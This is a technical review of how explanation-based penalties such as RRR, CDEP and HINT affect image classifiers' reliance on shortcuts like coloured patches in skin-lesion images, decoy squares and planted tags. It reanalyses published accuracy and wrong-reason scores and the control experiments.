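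It is hard to tell how much the low learning rate mattered. The supplement to Rieger and colleagues' paper gives a rate of 0.01 for the skin-lesion networks, but Nauta and colleagues took 0.00001, a thousand times lower, from the published code as the ordinary setting. Rieger and colleagues do not report training an unpenalised network with the same small batches and learning rate, which would have separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the settings.

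Friedrich and colleagues used the same batch size, 16, for every method. They measured accuracy on two test sets with the same malignant images. In one set, none of the benign images has a patch, while in the other all of them do. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Method | Benign images without patches | Benign images with patches | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 4.6 |
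| RRR | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 94.2 ± 0.3 | 6.1 |
| RRR-G | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 3.9 |
| CDEP | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 4.4 |
| HINT | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 5.1 |
| CE | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 92.6 ± 0.2 | 5.1 |
| RBR | 80.3 ± 5.6 | 94.5 ± 1.4 | 14.2 |

Here RRR does no visible harm. It scored within 0.3 points of the unpenalised network on the patch-free images and classified all of its training images correctly. So a gradient penalty does not by itself prevent a VGG-16 from learning to recognise lesions, and the AUC of 0.75 is probably due more to the training settings than to the method. This is not certain, because Friedrich and colleagues list penalty weights only for the two decoy datasets, and their RRR penalty on the skin lesions may have been weaker.

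CDEP's small lead does not reappear either. None of the methods improved accuracy on the patch-free images, although most reduced the weight that explanations put on the patches. The two studies use different measures, so the networks of Friedrich and colleagues could still have gained slightly in ranking without a change in accuracy.

### Why the images with patches are easier

Friedrich and colleagues take the higher scores on the second test set as a sign that the networks still use the patches to some extent. That is plausible, but the difference in scores is a poor measure of how much the networks use them, because benign images with patches seem to be easier to classify for other reasons.

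The first evidence is in the results of Rieger and colleagues. Their two test sets also share the same malignant images. If half of the benign images have patches, the AUC on all images is therefore the average of two others:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{without patches}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{with patches}}$$

The unpenalised network's AUC of 0.93 is the average of 0.87 and 0.99, so the network separates benign images with patches from malignant images almost perfectly. The network that never saw a patch in training cannot have learned the shortcut, yet it also separates them almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.98. Either the lesions beside patches are more clearly benign, or an unfamiliar coloured ellipse happens to lower the cancer score.

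Nauta and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the patches with inpainting, in which a second network fills a masked region with plausible content, in this case skin. They then measured specificity, the share of benign images that the model classifies as benign. They also retrained the classifier on data with all the patches inpainted. For both the original and retrained classifiers, an image counted as malignant if its predicted probability of cancer was above 0.4.

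| Benign test images | Specificity, original classifier | Specificity, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With a patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| With the patch inpainted | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Never had a patch | 0.537 | 0.586 |

The original classifier does 46 points better on images with patches than on images that never had one. Removing the patches narrows this gap by 21 points, which is a fair estimate of the shortcut's contribution. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the other 25 points may remain because patches occur more often beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign.

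The difference is still 41 points for the retrained classifier, although inpainting hardly affects its predictions. A network can thus show a large difference while relying very little on patches. However, only benign training images contained inpainted skin, so the retrained classifier might have learned to recognise traces of inpainting. Inpainting random regions of patch-free images lowered its detection of cancers from 0.868 to 0.793, and the original classifier's from 0.902 to 0.870. Nauta and colleagues see little sign of a new shortcut, but these figures are compatible with a weak one.

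### RBR and the score for always answering "benign"

Accuracy can look respectable on the ISIC images without much diagnostic skill, because most of the lesions are benign. If half of the 19,372 benign images have patches, 9,686 remain in a patch-free set, beside 2,282 malignant ones. A program that answers "benign" every time would then score

$$\frac{9{,}686}{9{,}686 + 2{,}282} \approx 0.81$$

Friedrich and colleagues' unpenalised network is only about 7 points better than this, and RBR, at 80.3%, is no better. RBR's score could suggest that its training collapsed and the network always predicted "benign".

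Its score on the other test set rules this out. About the same share of images there are benign, so a constant answer would again score 81%, but RBR scored 94.5%. Classifying every benign image with patches correctly would account for only 81 points. The other 13.5 must come from the malignant images, which make up 19% of the set, so RBR recognised at least 71% of the cancers. The malignant images are the same in both sets, so RBR's low score on the patch-free set comes from the benign lesions, of which it must have called between 18% and 24% malignant.

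The same calculation applies roughly to the other networks if we assume they correctly classified nearly all the benign images with patches. Under this assumption, the gap in accuracy is 0.81 times the rate of false alarms on benign lesions without patches. The F1 scores of Rieger and colleagues support the assumption, because every false alarm lowers F1, but adding the images with patches lowered it by at most 0.02 with any of their training methods.

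On this estimate, the unpenalised network found about 63% of the cancers and gave false alarms for 6% of the patch-free benign lesions. The figures are 70% and 8% for RRR, and 60% and 5% for CDEP. RRR's gap may therefore be larger because the network classified lesions as malignant more readily, which a doctor might prefer, and not because it relied more on the patches. The difference barely affects accuracy because the additional cancers found and the additional false alarms nearly cancel out.

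### Pasting patches beside malignant lesions

The most serious error for a patient is a missed cancer, which a patch could cause by leading the network to classify a malignant lesion as benign. This error cannot occur in either comparison because no malignant image in the data has a patch. On the full test set, using the patches only improves the network's performance. On the patch-free set, the patch feature is the same for every image, so it cannot change how the network ranks them. A patch-free test can show whether the shortcut kept the network from learning about lesions or made it overpredict cancer when no patch is present, but not how the network would classify a melanoma with a patch beside it.

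Nauta and colleagues created the missing images by cutting patches out of benign images and pasting them into malignant ones from the test set. They then removed by hand the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant images. They measured sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the classifier labels malignant.

| Classifier | Sensitivity, original images | Sensitivity, patch pasted in |
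|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.886 | 0.191 |
| Retrained on inpainted data | 0.839 | 0.512 |

The patch changed the diagnosis from cancer to benign in 69.5% of the malignant images, or 78% of those the original classifier had diagnosed correctly. A network that looks accurate on the ordinary test set would therefore miss four out of five cancers if a patch lay beside them.

The retrained classifier should never have seen a patch, but it still missed many more cancers when one was present. To check whether the pasted patches covered something important, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same regions with skin instead. The cancer probabilities changed little, so the patch itself was responsible. They suspect that the classifier behaves unpredictably because patches are unlike anything in its training data. Alternatively, the segmentation may have missed some patches, which would have remained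 in the training images and preserved part of the shortcut.

In either case, sensitivity with a pasted patch measures more than the learned shortcut, so a penalised network should be compared with the retrained classifier (0.512) as well as the original one (0.191). A penalty might also work better than inpainting here, because the network is still trained on images with patches and can learn to ignore them. Nauta and colleagues did not test a penalised network, while Rieger and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues evaluated theirs on images without pasted patches.

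Malignant images with pasted patches could also serve as validation images for choosing the penalty weight. This works only for a shortcut that people already know about and can cut out cleanly.

### A hidden pattern in melanoma images

In *From Hope to Safety*, a later comparison on ISIC images, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) used a different shortcut. They hid a text message in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images, depending on the network, by overwriting the last two or three binary digits of each colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this changes each one by at most 7, and people can hardly see the difference.

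The researchers trained several networks, including the compact convolutional network EfficientNet-B0, to distinguish eight diagnoses in these images, then tried to correct them in ten more epochs. They compared RRR with their own penalty on hidden-layer gradients. The RRR masks covered the whole picture because the pattern does. The researchers used one clean test set and another in which every image contained the pattern.

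| Network | Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, pattern in every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Unpenalised | 76.2% | 34.9% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 76.7% | 42.8% |
| VGG-16 | Hidden-layer penalty | 74.3% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Unpenalised | 81.8% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Hidden-layer penalty | 78.5% | 71.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Unpenalised | 84.2% | 62.9% |
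| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 83.1% | 68.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hidden-layer penalty | 78.7% | 75.6% |

RRR gained between 4 and 8 points on the images with the pattern, while the hidden-layer penalty gained between 13 and 22. This is expected because a mask over the whole image doesn't show which part to ignore, so RRR also discourages the network from using the lesion. Dreyer and colleagues say that RRR is effective only for shortcuts with a definite location. But when they planted a visible timestamp in ImageNet photographs, which a mask can isolate, RRR still gained only about 6 points with each network. The large masks are therefore probably not the only reason for its weak results. Ten epochs may be too few, or penalizing the input gradient may not work well on these deeper networks.

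The hidden-layer penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images, by 1.9 points with VGG-16, 3.3 with ResNet-18 and 5.5 with EfficientNet-B0. Dreyer and colleagues describe clean performance as not significantly hurt, which understates the drop for EfficientNet-B0, given that each score has a standard error of less than one point.

These results are weak evidence about the coloured patches, which are visible, local and confined to benign images. The experiment also does not measure missed cancers, because a pattern in melanoma images should mostly cause false alarms for melanoma. One advantage is that Dreyer and colleagues could add the shortcut to any test image. They also chose the penalty weights on validation images instead of the test set.

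### Rulers, dark corners and other shortcuts

Rulers are another shortcut in the ISIC data. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often place one beside a lesion that they consider cancerous. In a very rough count, they found some kind of ruler in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. If those shares are right, about 23% of the images with a ruler show cancer, twice the share in the whole dataset. A ruler is a much weaker signal than a patch, but both their unpenalised network and their CDEP network learned to use it. The masks covered only the patches, so the loss did not discourage either network from using rulers.

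Nauta and colleagues found the same shortcut by accident. When they inpainted random regions to check their method, the predicted probability of cancer fell sharply in a few images where the region contained ruler markings.

Friedrich and colleagues found that the dark corners of some images may be another shortcut. After they used RRR to train a network to ignore the patches, its Grad-CAM map for an example image highlighted these corners. They consider this a useful way to discover shortcuts, because suppressing a known one can reveal an unknown one. The corners also complicate their comparison, because the "patch-free" test set still contains them. A network that switched from patches to corners could keep its accuracy on that set without having learned anything more about lesions. For this reason, they used only the decoy datasets for most of their further tests.

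Dark corners are easy to locate. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes earlier work that detects them automatically or crops them away before classification. Skin tone is harder to deal with, because a mask would have to cover all the healthy skin in the image. *CAMEO* (2026) lists skin tone as a recurring shortcut in such datasets, along with the darkening towards the edges caused by the camera device. If photographs of one diagnosis more often show people with lighter skin, a network can treat the skin around the lesion as evidence.

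*ICON decomposition* (2026) controls the strength of the shortcut instead of relying on whatever the data contain. It uses 24,536 images from ISIC 2019, annotated for seven natural artefacts, including plasters and rulers. Its experiments add an artificial microscope artefact to a chosen percentage of the melanoma images to test whether a detection method's estimate of the shortcut's strength rises as the shortcut gets stronger. The paper aims to audit networks rather than compare penalties, but the same design could be used to compare penalties on a shortcut that is as realistic as a patch and as adjustable as a decoy square.

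Shortcuts affect large multimodal models, which process both images and text, as well as small convolutional networks. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that these models associate malignancy with the blue or purple pen marks that dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. Adding such marks to generated pictures of skin without lesions raised the predicted probability of cancer.

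## What the penalties do to the explanations

On the skin lesions without patches, none of the methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared made the networks more accurate, but several of them clearly changed the heat maps. To put a number on such changes, the researchers introduced the wrong-reason score (WR), the share of the masked region that an explanation highlights:

$$\text{WR}(X, M) = \frac{\sum b_\alpha\left(\text{norm}^+(\text{expl}_\theta(X))\right) \odot M}{\sum M}$$

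The function norm⁺ replaces negative values with zero and scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. Then b_α sets every value above a threshold α to 1 and every other value to 0. The sums run over all pixels. The score ranges from 0%, when no masked pixel exceeds the threshold, to 100%, when all of them do. Each network's score is an average over the test images that contain the shortcut, excluding any for which the method produces no explanation.

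### The score on a small map

Suppose an explanation method gives this map for a tiny image, with the decoy in the four cells at the top left and the digit at the bottom right:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 & -2 \\ 3 & -3 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 8 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Dividing by the maximum, 8, turns the decoy's values into 0.5, 0.125, 0.375 and 0. Friedrich and colleagues suggest using the average pixel value across all test-set maps as the threshold, α. If this were the only map, α would be 0.25. Two of the four decoy cells exceed it, so the score is 50%.

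The threshold removes faint noise, but it also discards the size of each value. With the same α, the decoy's values could fall from 4 and 3 to 2.4 and 2.2 without changing the score, but if both fell to 1.9, the score would be zero. The score would also fall to zero if the decoy's values stayed at 4 and 3 but the digit's highest value rose from 8 to 20.

A network can score zero without using the right reasons, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. It may use another shortcut outside the mask, such as the dark corners of the skin-lesion images. The explanation may also miss the masked shortcut, as input gradients do when a decoy is saturated. Discarding negative values can hide a shortcut too. If a network recognises a 9 by its nearly black square, brightening the square makes "9" less likely, so the gradient there may be negative and count as zero.

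Scores above zero are also hard to interpret. In the example, 6 of the 16 cells exceed the threshold, so a region of average importance would score about 38%. A network trained without decoys would be a natural baseline, but Friedrich and colleagues report no scores for one.

### Each penalty fits its own explanation

Every network was scored with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME alters parts of an image at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. None of the training methods uses LIME in its loss. The table gives the average scores in percent, where lower is better.

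| Method | Digits, input gradient | Digits, Grad-CAM | Digits, LIME | Clothing, input gradient | Clothing, Grad-CAM | Clothing, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
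| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| CE | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

On the digits, RRR lowers the score from 23.1% to 0.0% with input gradients, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME. RRR-G shows the opposite pattern, scoring 1.5% with Grad-CAM and 11.9% with input gradients. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explanation method, which is to be expected because the penalty and the score measure nearly the same thing. Once the input gradients under the mask are small, the RRR loss no longer pushes the network to change, even if a Grad-CAM map still highlights the square.

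The penalties also lower most of the scores they do not directly target. The paper claims a reduction for every method on every dataset, but 5 of its 54 scores are higher than without a penalty, including two for HINT and two for CDEP.

HINT's results show that the score can be misleading. On the digits, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, but its Grad-CAM score worsened from 38.7% to 46.8%. On the clothing, the Grad-CAM score improved from 34.8% to 27.8%, but accuracy stayed at 58%. The coarse Grad-CAM grid is probably part of the reason for this mismatch, because it mixes the corner with the object.

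RRR-G's scores on the clothing also make it look better than it is. It has the lowest Grad-CAM score and the second-lowest input-gradient score, but its accuracy is 11 points below RRR's. LIME scores on the clothing match test accuracy more closely. They rank the seven networks in the same order, except that HINT and the unpenalised network, which differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy, swap places. One dataset with seven networks is not much evidence, but it makes sense that an explanation that isn't part of the loss would be a better check. LIME also measures the effects of larger changes to the image, which is closer to what happens when the shade of a square changes.

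On both datasets, RRR is as accurate as a network trained without squares, so its LIME scores of about 30% may not mean that it still uses the squares. LIME usually varies whole patches of an image, and a patch that contains the square and some of its surroundings could receive weight for other reasons. A score of about 30% may be normal for LIME here.

### When explanations improve and accuracy does not

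On the skin lesions, where no method gained accuracy, the wrong-reason scores for images with patches were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 33.2 ± 0.2 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 63.6 ± 0.7 |
| RRR | 16.6 ± 8.7 | 27.4 ± 4.3 | 58.9 ± 1.4 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 34.7 ± 0.8 |
| RBR | 17.2 ± 1.4 | 28.5 ± 22.7 | 58.0 ± 0.6 |
| CDEP | 25.5 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 0.2 | 67.4 ± 0.0 |
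| HINT | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 22.0 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 0.0 |
| CE | 32.7 ± 0.0 | 36.6 ± 0.1 | 61.5 ± 0.9 |

RRR halves the input-gradient score, from 33.2% to 16.6%. The five runs varied a lot, but the drop is more than four times its standard error. Friedrich and colleagues take such reductions as proof that the methods are useful even when accuracy does not improve.

They may be right, because the wrong-reason score uses images with patches, while accuracy is measured on images without them. A test on images without patches cannot show how a network would classify a melanoma with a patch beside it.

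But a penalty can change the explanation without removing the shortcut. In the earlier example with the moved slope, the decoy still raised the logit by 1, even though its gradient was zero on every training image. With Grad-CAM, a stronger response to the lesion could lower the patch's normalised value without weakening the patch's effect on the prediction.

The LIME scores suggest that the methods differ in whether they change how the network treats patches or only change its explanations. With RRR, the LIME score falls by less than 5 points, so much of the improvement may be confined to the gradients. CDEP does very well on Grad-CAM, at 5.4%, but its LIME score is higher than the unpenalised network's. RRR-G lowers all three scores and almost halves the LIME score, even though its loss does not use LIME, so it is the most likely to have changed how the network treats patches. Pasting patches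 beside malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, would test this directly.

Individual heat maps are inconclusive. Friedrich and colleagues inspected 200 maps for each combination of training and explanation method, and found that different explanations of the same network sometimes contradicted each other. For one digit, the unpenalised network's Grad-CAM map did not highlight the square at all, although the network's low test accuracy shows that it relied on the squares. On a skin-lesion image, HINT's Grad-CAM map pointed to the lesion more reliably than RRR's. The wrong-reason score cannot measure that kind of improvement because it covers only the masked region.

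### Several explanations in one loss

If each penalty mainly improves its own explanation, one could penalise several explanations together. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tried this on the decoy datasets. (XIL stands for explanatory interactive machine learning, their term for training with human feedback on explanations.) Their loss adds up the separate penalties, each with its own weight:

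$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

They also scored the networks with integrated gradients. The results for DecoyMNIST, in percent, were as follows (the paper gives no accuracy for RRR-G combined with RBR):

| Penalties | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
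| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| RRR and RRR-G | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
| RRR and RBR | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 98.9 |
| RRR-G and RBR | 1.0 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 33.1 | – |
| All three | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 |

Combining RRR and RRR-G brings every score except LIME's close to zero. Most of this improvement is in explanations that the combined loss penalises directly, or in closely related ones. LIME is a more independent check, and its score falls only from 32.1% with RRR alone to 27.9% with all three penalties. Accuracy is also no higher than with RRR alone, so on this dataset the combinations mainly produce tidier heat maps.

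*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* also claims that RRR and RBR together can improve explanations unrelated to either penalty. The Grad-CAM evidence for this is weak. On the digits, the pair scores 11.8% and RRR alone 13.3%, a difference well within the spread between runs. On the clothing, the pair scores 21.2%, worse than RBR alone (16.0%).

Adding HINT shows that better explanations can come with lower accuracy. On the digits, RRR-G and HINT together score 1.0% by input gradient and 3.0% by Grad-CAM, but test accuracy is 94.6%, lower than with either method alone. Accuracy on the training images is lower still, at 93.2%, although the squares in those images still reveal the label. The network therefore seems to have ignored the squares but learned the digits less well.

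If RRR had merely moved the decoy's slope into the gaps between training values, integrated gradients should still have detected it, as long as their path crossed those gaps. RRR's integrated-gradient score of 0.0% suggests that this did not happen on DecoyMNIST, although the threshold could hide small values. CDEP also looks much better by this measure, scoring 6.8% on the digits and 12.5% on the clothing, compared with 41.3% and 38.9% without a penalty. Contextual decomposition and integrated gradients both divide the output among parts of the image, which may be why they agree. Friedrich and colleagues' earlier conclusion that CDEP does not remarkably reduce the wrong-reason score therefore depends on which explanation methods they chose.

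HINT's input-gradient score on the digits is 21.9% in this paper and 11.9% in the earlier one, with the same spread. One is probably a misprint. If 21.9% is correct, HINT hardly changed the gradients.

### Tags in the deeper layers

*Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* examines the network's internal layers instead of comparing explanations of its output. Its pictures for three chest X-rays, mentioned earlier, show the planted tags reappearing in the later blocks of a ResNet-18 trained with RRR or RBR, even though the input gradients of the same networks suggest that they ignore the tags. With TAP, the tags stay faint throughout.

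Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each tag lies in the quarter of the image with the largest input gradients or activations. The share expected by chance is 25%. The table compares these shares with the networks' scores before and after the tags change. Chest scores are F1 (higher is better), and knee scores are average errors in grades (lower is better).

| Network | Training | Tag in top quarter, input gradient | Tag in top quarter, last layer measured | Score, matching tags | Score, changed tags |
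|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, chest | Clean images | 0% | 6% | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| ResNet-18, chest | Unpenalised | 8% | 74% | 0.974 | 0.711 |
| ResNet-18, chest | RRR | 2% | 41% | 0.922 | 0.891 |
| ResNet-18, chest | RBR | 3% | 19% | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| ResNet-18, chest | TAP | 0% | 0% | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| VGG-16, knee | Clean images | 1% | 2% | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| VGG-16, knee | Unpenalised | 66% | 100% | 0.000 | 1.587 |
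| VGG-16, knee | RRR | 2% | 100% | 0.275 | 1.167 |
| VGG-16, knee | RBR | 64% | 97% | 0.410 | 1.422 |
| VGG-16, knee | TAP | 7% | 6% | 0.399 | 0.587 |

The chest results show that a tag can be visible in the activations without having much influence on the diagnosis. RRR leaves a fairly strong trace of the tag in the last block of the ResNet-18, but swapping the tags lowers its F1 score by only 0.03. With RBR, the trace is below the chance level on average and the score hardly changes. In the first three blocks, even the network trained on clean images has between 82% and 97% of the tag in the top quarter. It differs clearly from the unpenalised network only in the last block.

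The VGG-16 trained with RRR on the knees is a much more serious case. Its input gradients at the tag look almost as harmless as those of the network trained on clean images. But shuffling the tags raises its error from 0.275 to 1.167 grades, and on knees without tags its error is 1.243, compared with 0.486 for the network trained on clean images. It had learned very little about the knee itself. The penalty corrected the gradient explanation but left most of the shortcut in place, and the activations in the last layer correctly indicated that the network still relied on the tag.

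RRR failed for a different reason on the chest X-rays with DenseNet-121. Measured by input gradient, the tag's share of the top quarter was 8% with or without RRR, and the F1 scores were almost identical. The penalty had a very small weight and seems to have had practically no effect, so the tag had not been suppressed and could not reappear.

TAP penalises activations directly, so it has an advantage on measures based on them. Its low input-gradient shares are more informative, and the scores with changed tags confirm that its networks depend much less on the tags.

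### The weight of a Grad-CAM loss

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) examined how the weight of an explanation loss affects the heat maps. They used VinDr-CXR, a dataset of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. They made seven yes-or-no tasks from it, each for a different common finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each task had roughly 1,000 to 3,000 positive images and as many negative ones.

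Like HINT, their loss rewards weight on the right region. It keeps the half of the Grad-CAM map with the highest values, written Ĥ⁺, and measures how much of it lies outside the boxes:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{\sum \hat H^+ \odot M}{\sum \hat H^+}$$

M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. Faruqui and Dubey trained a DenseNet-121 with seven versions of this loss, which differ in the output score from which they compute the Grad-CAM map, and also with the ordinary loss alone. With four weights from 0.25 to 1 and seven diseases, this came to 224 networks. They used three measures of explanation quality:

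- Top-saliency precision is the share of the highlighted half of the map that lies inside the boxes.
- All-saliency precision is the share of the map's total weight that lies inside the boxes.
- Annotation coverage is the share of boxes in which the map highlights at least 1% of the area.

As the weight rose, all-saliency precision increased, while coverage and top-saliency precision fell. Median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly and accuracy varied more between tasks. The paper shows only one training run in detail, for fluid around the lungs at a weight of 0.25. Peak accuracy in that run was about 1% lower than with ordinary training. Faruqui and Dubey conclude that raising the weight changes the heat maps from broad to more concentrated, so users can choose the weight that suits their needs. They recommend computing the map from the squared difference between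 the two logits, which gave the most consistent results.

The fall in top-saliency precision is odd because the loss is exactly one minus this measure, so giving the loss more weight should normally raise the precision. One possible reason is that Ĥ⁺ consists of zeros and ones. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves all of them unchanged, so the loss as printed has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. If the code instead keeps the actual values in the top half of the map, the loss is closer to all-saliency precision, which did improve.

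Top-saliency precision is also limited when the boxes are small. Half of the map always counts as highlighted, so if a box covers 10% of the map, precision cannot exceed 20%. Coverage, by contrast, can be high for a diffuse map, because a map that highlights most of the chest touches nearly every box. The ordinary networks scored well for this reason.

Faruqui and Dubey trained only one network per setting and judged the explanations only with Grad-CAM, which their loss also uses. The decoy experiments show that an improvement is most likely to appear in explanations from the method used in the loss, whether or not the network has changed in other ways. Faruqui and Dubey also did not plant or alter any shortcut, so the similar accuracy cannot show whether the penalised networks relied less on irrelevant parts of the X-rays.

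## Controls with random, irrelevant and empty annotations

A penalty with a correct mask can raise accuracy because the network stops using the marked region, or because the extra loss term changes training in a way that would help wherever the mask was placed. To separate these effects, researchers train the network again with a mask that does not single out the shortcut. If this mask helps as much as the correct one, the gain does not depend on which region is marked. If it helps less, only the difference between the two gains depends on the region.

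Friedrich and colleagues ran this control on both decoy datasets. Their arbitrary mask was a 5×3-pixel block in the middle of the top or bottom edge, where it should touch neither the object nor the decoy square. For CE, they randomised the block's pixels in the added copies. The table shows the percentage-point gain in test accuracy over the unpenalised network.

| Method | Digits, correct mask | Digits, arbitrary mask | Clothing, correct mask | Clothing, arbitrary mask |
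|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 19.9 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 6.4 | 31.1 ± 2.9 | 1.4 ± 4.4 |
| RRR-G | 18.5 ± 1.8 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | 20.3 ± 4.2 | 7.9 ± 4.4 |
| RBR | 20.2 ± 1.2 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | 29.3 ± 3.3 | −37.3 ± 24.5 |
| CDEP | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 17.8 ± 1.7 | 18.4 ± 2.6 | 12.2 ± 4.8 |
| HINT | 17.7 ± 1.5 | 4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.1 ± 4.8 | −3.2 ± 18.2 |
| CE | 20.0 ± 1.3 | 0.3 ± 3.0 | 29.4 ± 3.3 | −1.2 ± 3.9 |

The share of a gain that depends on the mask is

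$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{gain}_{\text{correct}} - \text{gain}_{\text{arbitrary}}}{\text{gain}_{\text{correct}}}$$

With five runs per setting and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference in the numerator is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). This gives:

| Method | Digits, difference | Digits, share | Clothing, difference | Clothing, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 16.6 ± 2.9 | 83% | 29.7 ± 2.4 | 95% |
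| RRR-G | 22.7 ± 2.8 | over 100% | 12.4 ± 2.7 | 61% |
| RBR | 42.3 ± 17.7 | over 100% | 66.6 ± 11.1 | over 100% |
| CDEP | 0.4 ± 1.1 | 2% | 6.2 ± 2.4 | 34% |
| HINT | 13.6 ± 4.1 | 77% | 3.1 ± 8.4 | – |
| CE | 19.7 ± 1.5 | 99% | 30.6 ± 2.3 | over 100% |

These standard errors are probably too large. Most of the published spreads for correct masks equal the sum of the penalised and unpenalised networks' standard deviations (for RRR on the digits, 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2), but the unpenalised network cancels out of the difference.

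RRR and CE pass the control on both datasets. RRR's small gains with the arbitrary mask are well within the noise, so nearly all of its improvement comes from marking the right pixels. CDEP fails on the digits, where its accuracy is 97.1% with correct masks and 96.7% with a block that marks nothing. On the clothing, about a third of CDEP's gain depends on the mask.

RRR-G passes this control on the digits, but on the clothing it keeps almost 40% of its gain with the arbitrary mask. The coarse Grad-CAM grid does not explain this, because the cells over the middle of the top edge depend on roughly columns 7 to 22 of the image, while the squares occupy columns 1 to 4 and 25 to 28. The mask may not be entirely meaningless on this dataset, since many garments reach the edge of the image and it could cover part of a collar or a hem.

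RBR's share of more than 100% reflects failed training more than the value of its masks. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrary mask made some runs end in random guessing, and the figures fit this well. On the digits, two runs at 10% accuracy and three at 88% would give the reported average of 56.8% and almost the same spread. On the clothing, four runs at 10% and one at 65% would also match the reported figures. Marking the wrong region could therefore make an RBR network's training fail, but would do little harm to an RRR network.

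HINT's results on the clothing images are too erratic to interpret. Its accuracy rises by 21 points with half of the correct mask but doesn't improve with the full mask, and it varies by about 18 points with the arbitrary mask. The arbitrary mask also works differently for HINT, because HINT's loss rewards weight inside the block and discourages it everywhere else, including at the decoy and on the object.

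### The empty mask as a measure of noise

With an empty mask, the RRR penalty is exactly zero, so any difference from the unpenalised network is random variation. RRR gained 1.0 ± 2.8 points on the digits and 1.3 ± 3.9 on the clothing. RRR-G and RBR, whose penalties also vanish, gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points. All six differences are slightly positive, which could mean that the unpenalised baseline scored a little low by chance.

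With an empty mask, CDEP gained 3.5 ± 4.5 points on the digits and 6.0 ± 8.7 on the clothing. These gains differ from RRR's by 2.5 points (standard error 2.4) and 4.7 points (standard error 4.3), and neither difference is clearly more than noise, though Friedrich and colleagues regard CDEP's result as a second failed sanity check. The evidence against CDEP comes from the test with the arbitrary block, where it gained 14 points more on the digits than with the empty mask.

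### Why CDEP might gain from a meaningless mask

With the arbitrary block, the network scored 96.7%, so it must have learned the shapes of the digits. If it had stopped using the shades and learned nothing else, it would have scored 10%. CDEP therefore reduced the network's reliance on the decoy without any information about where the decoy was. Friedrich and colleagues do not explain this, and the following explanations are guesses.

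The most obvious possible cause is the penalty weight of 1,000,000. A penalty weighted this heavily could dominate early training, when an unpenalised network would be learning the shade rule, and so disrupt that rule wherever the mask lies. Rieger and colleagues got the same accuracy with weights no higher than 10,000, so their gain may depend more on the mask. Training with arbitrary blocks at several weights would test this.

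Another possibility is that the block resembles the decoy too closely. The block has 15 pixels and the decoy square has 16, and the same convolutional filters process both. If training weakens the filters' response to a small rectangle at the top edge, it may also weaken their response to a square in the corner. But RRR networks also share filters across the image and gained almost nothing from the block, so the resemblance alone does not explain why only CDEP would benefit.

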